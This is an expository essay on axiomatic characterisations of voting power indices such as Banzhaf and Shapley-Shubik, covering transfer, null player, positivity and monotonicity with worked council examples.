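# Axiomatic characterisations of voting power indices and the role of the preference distribution

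## Voting rules, pivotal voters and the two classical indices

A power index assigns each voter under a voting rule a number that measures how much that voter can affect the outcome. Political scientists and lawyers use these indices to compare seats in bodies whose members have unequal roles, such as the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union and the UN Security Council. The numbers depend only on the rule, and not on what members want on a particular issue, how well they argue or who gets on with whom, so this is called a priori voting power.

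Power in this sense can differ a good deal from voting weight. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, where a proposal passes if members with more than half of the votes support it. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest hold 52 per cent between them. All three members are therefore in the same position, and a sensible measure should give them the same number.

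### Simple games and weighted games

The council's rule can be described by which groups can pass a proposal. A group of voters is called a coalition, and a yes-no rule is written as a function $v$ on coalitions, with $v(S)=1$ if a proposal passes when exactly the members of $S$ vote yes, and $v(S)=0$ if it fails. $S$ is called winning in the first case and losing in the second. The rule is a simple game if the empty set loses, the set $N$ of all voters wins, and adding voters never turns a win into a loss. A simple game is therefore determined by its minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that lose if any member leaves. For the council, with members A, B and C, these are AB, AC and BC.

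A simple game is weighted if there is a quota $q$ and a non-negative weight for every voter such that a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least $q$. The usual notation is $[q; w_1, \dots, w_n]$. The same rule has many such descriptions. The council is $[51; 48, 37, 15]$, but also $[50; 49, 48, 2]$ and $[2; 1, 1, 1]$, which is a good reason not to infer power from the weights.

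Sometimes a rule stated without weights can be written as a weighted voting rule. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Ignoring abstention (which matters a lot in practice), this rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each other member a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The permanent members have a combined weight of 35 and need four of the other members to reach the quota. If one permanent member votes no, the remaining fourteen members reach only 38.

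Other rules cannot be represented by weights. Take six voters in three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and let a coalition win if it contains at least one complete pair. Then AB and CDEF win, while ACE and BDF lose. If weights existed, the two winning coalitions would together weigh at least $2q$ and the two losing ones less than $2q$. But both totals equal the combined weight of all six voters, so no such weights exist. Napel lists the qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU and the US federal legislative process as real examples. An index that covers such rules has to be defined in terms of the winning coalitions.

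### Joins, meets and unanimity games

Two rules for the same voters can be combined in two ways. A coalition wins in their join, $v \vee w$, if it wins under either rule, and in their meet, $v \wedge w$, if it wins under both. A parliament with two chambers is a meet, because a bill needs enough supporters in each. Joins and meets of simple games are also simple games. One of the classical axioms, transfer, relates a voter's power in two rules to their power in the join and meet.

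Unanimity games are the simplest rules to combine. For a non-empty set $T$ of voters, a coalition wins in the unanimity game $u_T$ exactly when it contains every member of $T$. Voters outside $T$ do not affect the outcome. If $T$ has a single member, that member is a dictator.

Every simple game is the join of the unanimity games of its minimal winning coalitions. For example, the three-member council is $u_{AB} \vee u_{AC} \vee u_{BC}$, and the rule with three pairs is $u_{AB} \vee u_{CD} \vee u_{EF}$. The meet of two unanimity games is also a unanimity game, $u_S \wedge u_T = u_{S \cup T}$, because a coalition contains both $S$ and $T$ exactly when it contains $S \cup T$. Many uniqueness proofs for power indices rely on these facts. They first determine the index on unanimity games, where the axioms leave little choice, and then extend the result to every other rule using joins and meets.

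### The Banzhaf index

A swing for voter $i$ is a coalition $S$ of other voters that loses without $i$ and wins with $i$. If the members of $S$ vote yes and everyone else except $i$ votes no, $i$'s vote decides the outcome, and $i$ is pivotal. In the formula below, the bracket equals 1 if $S$ is a swing for $i$ and 0 otherwise.

With $n$ voters there are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions that leave out $i$. The Banzhaf index is the fraction of them that are swings:

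$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

Equivalently, it is the probability that $i$ is pivotal when every other member independently votes yes or no with probability one half each. In the council, there are four possible coalitions of members other than A: the empty coalition, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. A is pivotal when exactly one of B and C votes yes, so A's index is 2/4. B and C have the same index.

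In a rule with five voters, let the quota be 51 and let A, B, C, D and E have weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. Voter A has a swing whenever the total weight of the other yes voters is between 16 and 50. Of the sixteen possible coalitions of the other voters, five fall outside this range. The empty coalition and those consisting of C, D or E alone lose even if A joins, while BCDE, with weight 65, wins without A. A has a swing in the remaining eleven.

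| Others voting yes | Swings for A | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One voter | B | 1 |
| Two voters | BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE | 6 |
| Three voters | BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 4 |

A's index is therefore 11/16. Voter B has five swings (A, AC, AD, AE and CDE), so its index is 5/16. Voters C, D and E have three swings each (for C, these are AD, AE and BDE), so each has an index of 3/16.

These numbers add up to 25/16, and the definition does not require them to add up to 1. Many applied studies divide by the total to get shares, here 11/25, 5/25 and three times 3/25. These shares are no longer probabilities of being pivotal, and using them can reverse a comparison between rules. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) compares $[3; 1, 1, 1, 0]$ with $[3; 1, 1, 1, 1]$. Under the first rule, three voters must agree and the fourth is irrelevant. Under the second, any three of the four suffice.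 When the fourth vote starts to count, the first voter's probability of being pivotal rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but their share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4. For these reasons, "Banzhaf index" here means the undivided probability.

If votes are independent and each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, a voter gets the outcome they voted for with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_i(v)$. A council member with an index of 1/2 therefore wins three times out of four. A direct count gives the same result, because the member loses only when both of the others vote the opposite way.

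### The Shapley-Shubik index

The second classical index, the Shapley-Shubik index, counts orderings of the voters instead of coalitions. If all the voters declare support one by one in some order, the coalition of supporters starts out losing and ends up winning. Exactly one voter, called the pivotal voter, makes it winning by joining. The Shapley-Shubik index of voter $i$ is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which $i$ is pivotal.

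Counting orderings amounts to counting swings with unequal weights. Suppose $S$ is a swing for $i$ and has $s$ members. Voter $i$ makes the difference in every ordering that begins with the members of $S$, in any of their $s!$ arrangements, continues with $i$, and ends with the remaining $n-s-1$ voters in any arrangement. Hence

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

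With five voters, the weight of a swing is 1/5 if $S$ is empty or contains all four others, 1/20 if it has one or three members, and 1/30 if it has two. The weights of voter A's eleven swings in the five-voter rule sum to $1 \times \tfrac{1}{20} + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{30} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = \tfrac{9}{20}$. The sum is $\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{3}{30} + \tfrac{1}{20} = \tfrac{1}{5}$ for B and $\tfrac{2}{30} + \tfrac{1}{20} = \tfrac{7}{60}$ for C.

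| Voter | Weight | Swings (of 16) | Banzhaf | Orderings (of 120) | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 11 | 11/16 | 54 | 9/20 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 5/16 | 24 | 1/5 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | 3 | 3/16 | 14 | 7/60 |

Every ordering has one pivotal voter, so the Shapley-Shubik numbers always add up to 1. They are slightly higher than the Banzhaf shares for the largest voter, A (45 per cent against 44), and slightly lower for the small voters. The two indices always rank the voters of a weighted game in the same order, but their rankings differ for some rules that cannot be expressed with weights.

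The difference is larger in a unanimity game whose set $T$ has $t$ members. Each member has a Shapley-Shubik index of $1/t$ but a Banzhaf index of $1/2^{t-1}$, the probability that all the other members vote yes. If the three-member council switched from majority to unanimity, each member's Banzhaf index would drop from 1/2 to 1/4, while the Shapley-Shubik index would stay at 1/3.

The usual motivation for ordering the voters in a yes-no vote is a story about how support for a motion builds up. The keenest supporters join first, and the voter who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the motion needs. This voter is in the best position to ask for concessions. If nothing is known about who will be keen on which motions, it is natural to treat all orderings as equally likely.

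### Where the two indices came from

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first of these measures in 1946, while thinking about how to allot votes in an assembly of nations. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This is half the Banzhaf index, and Penrose doubled his measure in 1952. Almost nobody took it up. The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the second index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), as an application of a general solution for cooperative games that Shapley had found the year before. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented Penrose's measure in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently required that votes be as nearly equal in worth as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to show that weighted voting was a poor way to comply.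 His argument had some success in court. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf 1968) reported that New York's highest court had struck down two weighted voting plans and required a mathematical analysis of such plans. The political scientist Douglas Rae in 1969 and the sociologist James Coleman in 1971 each arrived at close relatives of the same measure, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work.

Penrose's definition assigns a probability to each pattern of votes, and the index is the probability of some event, such as being pivotal. The index is easy to interpret, but it is only as good as the assumed probabilities. In a 1965 article, Banzhaf tried to avoid such assumptions by counting voting combinations without taking a view on how likely each was, although giving them equal weight makes little sense unless they are assumed equally likely. By 1968 Banzhaf was calling all combinations equally likely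 a priori.

An axiomatic characterisation starts instead from a list of properties that an index should have, called axioms, and proves that exactly one index, or exactly one family of indices, has them all. The proof must show both that the index has these properties and that no other index does. A careful author also shows that every axiom is needed by giving, for each one, a different index that violates it and satisfies the rest. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) does this for a new characterisation of the Shapley-Shubik index. Halving the index breaks only the requirement that the numbers add up to 1, and giving every voter $1/n$ under every rule breaks only the requirement that a voter who is never pivotal gets zero. Such a theorem involves no voting probabilities, but one needs a reason to accept the axioms.

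The two approaches developed separately largely because their inventors were working on different problems. Shapley's 1953 theorem used axioms to characterise a way of dividing a payoff among players, so the voting index based on it came with axioms and with values that sum to 1. Penrose and Banzhaf asked how often a single vote changes the result, which can be expressed as a count or a probability and has no fixed total across voters. Felsenthal and Machover call the first notion P-power, a voter's expected share of a prize, and the second I-power, for influence. They prefer I-power for voting, and they blame decades of confusion on Penrose's work being forgotten and the game-theoretic view taking over. Their history is partisan, but the confusion was real. Critics regularly faulted the Banzhaf index for dividing a prize badly, although it was never meant to divide one.

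The first axiomatic claim about voting power was also wrong as it stood. Shapley and Shubik asserted that any index other than theirs would lead to inconsistency, and a footnote bases this claim on symmetry and additivity, citing Shapley's 1953 proof. That proof covers all cooperative games and requires adding games together. The sum of two simple games is not a simple game, because a coalition that wins in both has the value 2. Pradeep Dubey repaired the result in 1975 by replacing additivity with a condition on joins and meets. Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) then derived the Banzhaf index from axioms as well. Both indices now had an axiomatic and a probabilistic definition, so it was possible to ask how the axioms and the probabilities were related.

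*Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) describes both classical indices as measuring how sensitive the outcome is to a change in one voter's preferences, under different assumptions about how likely the various preferences are. How much of a power index do reasonable axioms determine, and how much depends on the choice of a probability distribution over how people vote? Can an index defined as the sensitivity of outcomes to a voter's preferences be characterised without first choosing that distribution?

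## Symmetry, null player, positivity and transfer

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices often differ, but they share several properties. Below, $\varphi$ is any power index and $\varphi_i(v)$ is the power of voter $i$ under the rule $v$. The set $N$ of $n$ voters is fixed, so every axiom compares rules for the same people.

### Symmetry

A voter's power should depend on their role under the rule and not on their name. To state this exactly, take a permutation $\pi$ of the voters and let $\pi v$ be the rule with $(\pi v)(S) = v(\pi(S))$. This is the old rule with new labels: voter $i$ now has the role that $\pi(i)$ had before. Symmetry, which some authors call anonymity, requires

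$$\varphi_i(\pi v) = \varphi_{\pi(i)}(v).$$

In the three-member council every relabelling gives back the same rule, so a symmetric index must give A, B and C the same number.

Abe constructs an index that fails symmetry. Abe lists the voters in alphabetical order and gives a voter 1/2 for being pivotal in that order and another 1/2 for being pivotal in the reverse order. In the council, B is pivotal in both orders, so B gets 1 while A and C get 0. That might be reasonable for a chamber that calls on its members in a fixed order, but then the order is part of the rule, and a simple game does not include it.

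Some theorems use equal treatment, a weaker axiom than symmetry. It requires two voters to have the same power under a single rule if replacing one with the other never changes whether a coalition wins. An index that equals the Shapley-Shubik index, except that it doubles every voter's number when A is a dictator, satisfies equal treatment but not symmetry, because A gets 2 as dictator while B gets 1 as dictator.

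### Null player and dummy

A voter is a null player if they have no swings. Malawski (2002) notes in *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index* that this is equivalent to belonging to no minimal winning coalition. The null player axiom gives such a voter zero power.

A voter can have votes and still be a null player. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, three countries had four votes each, two had two and Luxembourg had one, for a total of seventeen. Proposals from the Commission needed twelve. Luxembourg was a null player because the other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so its single vote could never take a proposal from eleven to twelve.

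A measure of success, as opposed to influence, fails the null player axiom. If votes are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, even a null player gets the outcome they voted for half the time, by chance.

The dummy axiom is stronger than the null player axiom. A dummy is a voter $i$ who adds to every coalition exactly what $i$ is worth alone, so that $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) + v(\{i\})$ for every $S$ without $i$. (Many authors use "dummy" only for a null player.) In a simple game, a dummy is a null player if $v(\{i\}) = 0$ and a dictator if $v(\{i\}) = 1$. In the second case no coalition without $i$ can win, because adding $i$ would raise its value to 2. The axiom sets $\varphi_i(v) = v(\{i\})$ for every dummy, so a null player gets 0 and a dictator gets 1. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, describes the axiom as introducing a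 scale of measurement. Penrose's original measure, half the Banzhaf index, satisfies the null player axiom but not the dummy axiom, because a dictator gets only 1/2.

### Positivity

Positivity here requires only that $\varphi_i(v) \ge 0$ for every voter and every rule. In a simple game an extra yes vote never turns a win into a loss, so it would be odd for a voter to have less power than one whose vote never affects the outcome. In *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (2020), positivity also excludes an index that gives every voter zero under some rule.

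An index can have all the other properties and still fail positivity. Suppose an index for three voters gives a voter 1 for each swing in which neither or both of the others vote yes, and $-\tfrac12$ for each swing in which exactly one does. This index is symmetric, and null players get zero. A dictator has all four swings and gets $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 1 = 1$. But a council member's two swings both involve exactly one other yes vote, so each member has a power of $-1$.

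### From additivity to transfer

Shapley's 1953 characterisation used additivity, $\varphi(v + w) = \varphi(v) + \varphi(w)$. The sum of two simple games is never a simple game, so every index on simple games satisfies this requirement trivially, including those that Shapley and Shubik thought they had excluded. Averaging two simple games does not help, because a coalition that wins in only one of them would have the value 1/2. More generally, *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) points out that linear combinations of simple games are almost never simple games.

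Dubey's way round this in 1975 rests on a fact about pairs of numbers: $x + y = \max\{x,y\} + \min\{x,y\}$. Applied to each coalition in turn, it gives

$$v + w = (v \vee w) + (v \wedge w).$$

The sum is not a simple game, but the join and the meet are, so an index has values for both. The transfer axiom requires

$$\varphi(v \vee w) + \varphi(v \wedge w) = \varphi(v) + \varphi(w).$$

Any index that is a fixed weighted sum of the values $v(S)$ satisfies transfer, and both classical indices are sums of this kind. For example, with three voters, the rule $u_{AB}$ requires A and B to agree, and $u_{AC}$ requires A and C to agree. A's Banzhaf index is 1/2 under each rule. Under their join, A needs B or C, and A's index is 3/4. Under their meet, all three must agree, and A's index is 1/4. A's indices under the join and meet therefore sum to 1, as they do under the two original rules.

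Transfer also makes sense for cooperative games in general, where additivity implies it. Feltkamp (1995), in *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values*, showed that weakening additivity to transfer does not change the result.

### Deleting a winning coalition

Written with joins and meets, transfer is hard to interpret. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, proposed a clearer restatement, which concerns one coalition at a time. Let $S$ be a minimal winning coalition of $v$, other than $N$ itself, and let $v_{-S}$ be the rule under which $S$ loses and nothing else changes. This is still a simple game, because every larger coalition containing $S$ still wins. In this form, transfer requires

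$$\varphi_i(v) - \varphi_i(v_{-S}) = \varphi_i(w) - \varphi_i(w_{-S})$$

for every voter $i$ and any two rules $v$ and $w$ in which $S$ is a minimal winning coalition. Deleting $S$ changes a voter's power by the same amount whatever the rest of the rule looks like.

The two forms are equivalent. Suppose the join-and-meet form holds. The join of $v_{-S}$ and the unanimity game $u_S$ is $v$, and under their meet the winning coalitions are those that contain $S$ and at least one more voter. So $\varphi(v) - \varphi(v_{-S})$ equals the power under $u_S$ minus the power under that meet, neither of which depends on $v$.

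For the converse, adding to $v \wedge w$ the coalitions that win under $v$ but not under $w$, one at a time and largest first, gives $v$. Adding the same coalitions in the same order to $w$ gives $v \vee w$. Each coalition is a minimal winning coalition when it is added, so it changes power by the same amount in both cases. Hence $\varphi(v) - \varphi(v \wedge w) = \varphi(v \vee w) - \varphi(w)$, which is transfer.

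When $S$ stops winning, each member of $S$ loses exactly one swing, the one where only the other members of $S$ vote yes, and each outsider gains exactly one, where only the members of $S$ vote yes. The Banzhaf index therefore falls by $1/2^{n-1}$ for members and rises by the same amount for outsiders. Removing AB from the winning coalitions under the council's majority rule lowers the Banzhaf index of A and B from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises that of C from 1/2 to 3/4. The Shapley-Shubik index falls from 1/3 to 1/6 for A and B, and rises from 1/3 to 2/3 for C.

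The restatement also suits the class of rules that Laruelle and Valenciano worked with, in which two disjoint coalitions can never both win. Deleting a winning coalition from such a rule always gives another rule in the class, but the join of two such rules can fall outside it. For example, if A alone wins under one rule and B alone wins under another, both win alone under the join.

### Is transfer more than a convenience?

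Malawski complained that transfer, "while mathematically convenient, has no natural interpretation". Dubey's equation equates a voter's total power under two rules with the total under two others, and it is hard to think of a reason to care about such totals. Malawski instead proposed uniform transfer, which requires that if exactly one losing coalition becomes winning, all its members gain the same amount and all outsiders lose the same amount. This axiom compares different voters after one change, whereas transfer compares the effects of one change under different rules.

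The usual reply is the restatement, which Haimanko considers "conceptually clearer" than the original. Einy and Haimanko (2011) interpret it in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* to mean that a change in power depends only on the change in the voting rule. Malawski's own proof comes close to the same idea. His indices add up to 1 by definition, and he shows that under uniform transfer the effect of deleting a coalition does not depend on the rest of the rule, except perhaps on whether the coalition's complement also wins.

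So transfer has a meaning, but one can still reject it. Suppose the coalition AB stops winning. Under the council's majority rule, B's Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and B can still win with C. Under the rule where A needs B or C, B's index falls from 1/4 to 0, because AB was B's only minimal winning coalition. Transfer requires the two losses to be equal. This is reasonable if power is a tally over all the ways the votes could fall, since the outcome changes in exactly one of them under both rules. It is much less obvious if power is a bargaining position, because losing a partner ought to hurt more when there is no other.

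### Three indices that violate transfer

The normalised Banzhaf index divides each voter's Banzhaf index by the total for all voters. The Holler-Packel index is the number of minimal winning coalitions a voter belongs to, divided by the total of these counts for all voters. The nucleolus divides one unit among the voters. A coalition's shortfall is 1 if it wins or 0 if it loses, minus the total its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

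All three indices are symmetric, give null players zero and add up to 1. Dubey proved in 1975 that only the Shapley-Shubik index has these properties and also satisfies transfer, so all three must violate transfer. Napel makes the same argument for the nucleolus. The rules $u_{AB}$ and $u_{AC}$ show the violation directly. The table gives A's power.

| Index | $u_{AB}$ | $u_{AC}$ | Sum | Join | Meet | Sum |
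|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 14/15 |
| Holler-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Nucleolus | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The normalised Banzhaf index fails transfer because the total it divides by changes from rule to rule. The Holler-Packel index fails it because deleting a coalition can make other coalitions minimal winning. Deleting AB from $u_{AB}$ makes ABC minimal winning, but deleting AB from the join does not, because ABC contains AC, which still wins.

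The nucleolus violates transfer because a player's share depends on whether its partners could win without it. Under the join, A can win with either B or C, so any share for B would leave A and C with less than the whole unit that they could win without B. The same holds for C, so A gets everything. Napel regards the nucleolus as a compelling measure when members vote on how to divide a surplus, because it matches the expected shares in some standard bargaining models, and he cites empirical support from the EU. Violating transfer is hardly a defect for that purpose.

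Abe weakens transfer by requiring it only for rules without a veto player, a voter whom every winning coalition must include, and adds self-duality. Self-duality requires each voter to have the same power under a rule and its dual, in which a coalition wins if it can block a proposal under the original rule. Together with equal treatment, the null player axiom and a total power of 1, these axioms uniquely determine the Shapley-Shubik index. The proof uses the fact that a rule with a veto player has a dual without one unless the rule is a dictatorship. This weakens transfer only modestly, though, because self-duality extends the restricted axiom to the duals of those rules.

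### Reducing an index to n numbers

Transfer matters for uniqueness proofs because, together with symmetry and the null player axiom, it means that a short list of numbers determines the whole index. These numbers are the values $f(t)$, where $f(t)$ is the power of a member of $T$ in the unanimity game $u_T$ and $T$ has $t$ members. By symmetry, $f(t)$ is the same for every member of $T$ and every set of size $t$. By the null player axiom, voters outside $T$ get zero. For the Banzhaf index $f(t) = 1/2^{t-1}$, and for the Shapley-Shubik index $f(t) = 1/t$.

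Now take majority rule with three voters, which is $u_{AB} \vee u_{AC} \vee u_{BC}$. The meet of $u_{AB}$ and $u_{AC}$ is $u_{ABC}$, so by transfer the power under their join is

$$\varphi(u_{AB} \vee u_{AC}) = \varphi(u_{AB}) + \varphi(u_{AC}) - \varphi(u_{ABC}).$$

For A this is $2f(2) - f(3)$, and for B and C it is $f(2) - f(3)$. Next, join this rule with $u_{BC}$. A coalition that wins under both must contain all three voters, so the meet is again $u_{ABC}$. A therefore gains nothing from $u_{BC}$ and loses another $f(3)$, while B and C each gain $f(2)$ and lose $f(3)$. Every voter ends up with

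$$2f(2) - 2f(3).$$

With the Banzhaf values this is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and with the Shapley-Shubik values it is $1 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. A direct count gives the same numbers.

The method works for any rule. If the minimal winning coalitions are $T_1, \dots, T_k$, repeated use of transfer gives

$$\varphi(v) = \sum_{\emptyset \ne I \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\}} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, \varphi\big(u_{\bigcup_{m \in I} T_m}\big),$$

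where the sum runs over all non-empty selections of minimal winning coalitions, with a plus sign for an odd number of them and a minus sign for an even number. Einy and Haimanko use this formula, and Abe proves it by induction on $k$. Every term on the right is a unanimity game, so $f(1), \dots, f(n)$ determine the whole index. In the five-voter rule with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the minimal winning coalitions are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE, and the formula gives:

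| Voter | Power | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $f(2) + 3f(3) - 5f(4) + f(5)$ | 11/16 | 9/20 |
| B | $f(2) - 2f(4) + f(5)$ | 5/16 | 1/5 |
| C, D, E (each) | $2f(3) - 3f(4) + f(5)$ | 3/16 | 7/60 |

Equal treatment would have been enough here. Let $R$ be a set of voters without $i$ and $j$, and consider the rule under which a coalition wins if it contains $R$ and at least one of the two. By transfer, the power of $i$ under this rule is its power in the unanimity game on $R \cup \{i\}$ minus its power in the unanimity game on $R \cup \{i,j\}$, and likewise for $j$. Since $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable both under this rule and in the latter game, $i$ has the same power in the unanimity game on $R \cup \{i\}$ as $j$ has in the one on $R \cup \{j\}$. Swapping one member at a time shows that all unanimity games on coalitions of the same size give their members the same power.

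The axioms do not restrict the $n$ numbers any further. Einy and Haimanko show that the indices satisfying symmetry, null player and transfer are exactly those of the form

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

where the weights $p_0, \dots, p_{n-1}$ can be any real numbers. These are weighted counts of swings in which the weight depends only on how many others vote yes. A list of weights corresponds to exactly one list of values $f(t)$. For three voters, $f(3) = p_2$, $f(2) = p_1 + p_2$ and $f(1) = p_0 + 2p_1 + p_2$, and these equations are easy to solve for the weights.

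The dummy axiom sets $f(1) = 1$ and leaves the other $n - 1$ values of $f$ free. On its own it does little to fix a scale, because $f(1)$ enters the formula only when some voter can pass a proposal alone. Haimanko's dictatorial index, $\varphi_i(v) = v(\{i\})$, satisfies the dummy axiom, transfer and symmetry, but it gives all three council members zero because every $f(t)$ other than $f(1)$ is 0. An efficiency axiom, which makes the voters' indices add up to 1, would set every $f(t)$ to $1/t$.

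Positivity restricts the free numbers but does not determine them. Under a rule that needs $s + 1$ votes out of $n$, all of a voter's swings involve exactly $s$ other yes votes, so the voter's power is $p_s$ times the number of such swings. Positivity, which requires that no voter has negative power under any rule, therefore holds exactly when none of the weights is negative. For three voters this means $f(3) \ge 0$, $f(2) \ge f(3)$ and $f(1) + f(3) \ge 2f(2)$. The index that gave each council member a power of $-1$ has $f(1) = 1$, $f(2) = \tfrac12$ and $f(3) = 1$, which breaks the second condition. If the index also satisfies the dummy axiom, the weights of all the coalitions without voter $i$ add up to 1, so one can interpret them as probabilities of how the others vote.

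## Monotonicity: what it excludes and what it does not

Symmetry and positivity do not prevent an index from giving a voter with a stronger role less power than a voter with a weaker one. Monotonicity axioms are meant to prevent this, but three different properties share the name, and they exclude different indices. Local monotonicity compares two voters by their weights, respect for desirability compares them by the coalitions they can turn into winning ones, and strong monotonicity compares one voter's position under two voting rules.

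### Weight and desirability

An index is locally monotone if, in every weighted game, $w_i \ge w_j$ implies $\varphi_i(v) \ge \varphi_j(v)$. Under such an index, a heavier voter may have the same power as a lighter one, as in the three-member council, but never less.

Desirability needs no weights. In the 1950s the mathematician John Isbell called voter $i$ at least as desirable as voter $j$ if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) \ge v(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}.$$

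Voter $i$ is at least as desirable as voter $j$ if $i$ can take $j$'s place in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins. An index respects desirability if $\varphi_i(v) \ge \varphi_j(v)$ whenever $i$ is at least as desirable as $j$. In a weighted game a heavier voter can always replace a lighter one, so an index that respects desirability is also locally monotone.

Desirability also ranks voters under many rules that have no weights, though it sometimes leaves a pair unranked. For example, if a coalition wins exactly when it contains the pair AB, CD or EF, then replacing C with A in CD makes it lose, and so does replacing A with C in AB. Neither A nor C is at least as desirable as the other, so the axiom does not apply to them.

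### Two indices that fail

Deegan and Packel proposed an index in 1978 that assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that the members divide the spoils equally. If $M(v)$ is the set of minimal winning coalitions, a voter's expected share is

$$DP_i(v) = \frac{1}{|M(v)|} \sum_{T \in M(v),\, i \in T} \frac{1}{|T|}.$$

The Holler-Packel index counts a player's memberships in minimal winning coalitions without dividing a payoff among the members, because it treats the outcome as a public good that every member of the winning coalition enjoys in full. Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, accept that larger coalitions form, but they attribute these to luck, similar preferences or tradition and therefore do not count them when measuring power.

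Both indices fail in the five-voter rule with quota 51:

| Voter | Weight | Minimal winning coalitions | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | AB, ACD, ACE, ADE | 4/15 | 18/60 | 11 |
| B | 20 | AB, BCDE | 2/15 | 9/60 | 5 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | three each (for C: ACD, ACE, BCDE) | 3/15 | 11/60 | 3 |

B has more votes than C and can replace C in any coalition, but both indices give B less power. B's extra votes cause this because they let A and B win without a third member, whereas A and C have only 50 votes. B is still pivotal in ABC, ABD and ABE, but the third member is superfluous, so these coalitions are not minimal and the indices do not count them. All three coalitions in which C is pivotal are minimal.

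A reversal like this cannot happen if all minimal winning coalitions have the same size, as Freixas and Kurz (2014) show in *The cost of getting local monotonicity*. Suppose $i$ is at least as desirable as $j$, and replace $j$ with $i$ in a minimal winning coalition that contains $j$ but not $i$. The new coalition still wins, and it is minimal because no winning coalition is smaller. So $i$ belongs to at least as many minimal winning coalitions as $j$.

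Freixas and Kurz also looked for mixtures of the Holler-Packel and Banzhaf counts that are locally monotone. In the five-voter rule, B's value reaches C's once the Banzhaf count has a weight of one third. They found that the mixture must be closer to Banzhaf than to Holler-Packel to be locally monotone for weighted games in general.

### Does a reversal disqualify an index?

In a 1998 book, Felsenthal and Machover called indices that violate monotonicity "pathological". If B has more votes than C, B can contribute whatever C can to a coalition, and sometimes more, so it is hard to see how C could have more influence. The political scientist Brian Barry compared such an index to a thermometer that does not show a higher temperature in a flame. We would conclude that the thermometer is broken, not that we had learned something new about heat.

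The reversal also means that a player can raise its Holler-Packel or Deegan-Packel index by giving up votes. Suppose B gives up five votes, so that B, C, D and E all have 15, and the quota stays at 51. B's Holler-Packel index rises from 2/15 to 2/11, and its Deegan-Packel index also rises. Its Banzhaf index falls from 5/16 to 4/16.

Deegan and Packel, Holler, and Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn take the opposite view. In *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, Braham and Steffen (2002) summarise their argument that if the account of coalition formation behind an index is reasonable, we have to accept what follows from it, and that there is empirical evidence that small players sometimes do better than large ones. Holler and Napel add that an index should be able to show whether a particular rule is locally monotonic. They argue that an index that can never show a reversal is no help in designing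 rules that avoid one.

This last argument assumes that more weight can really bring less power, which is the point in dispute. Holler and Napel also reject the objection about giving up votes, because none of the established indices assumes that players rationally pursue particular preferences. But they suggest that B might want to form a bloc with another voter to escape its bad position, which seems to rely on the same kind of reasoning.

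For influence over the outcome, the case against the two indices seems to me hard to answer.

They are easier to defend as forecasts of who gets the spoils, but those forecasts are only as reliable as the assumption that AB is no more likely to form than BCDE.

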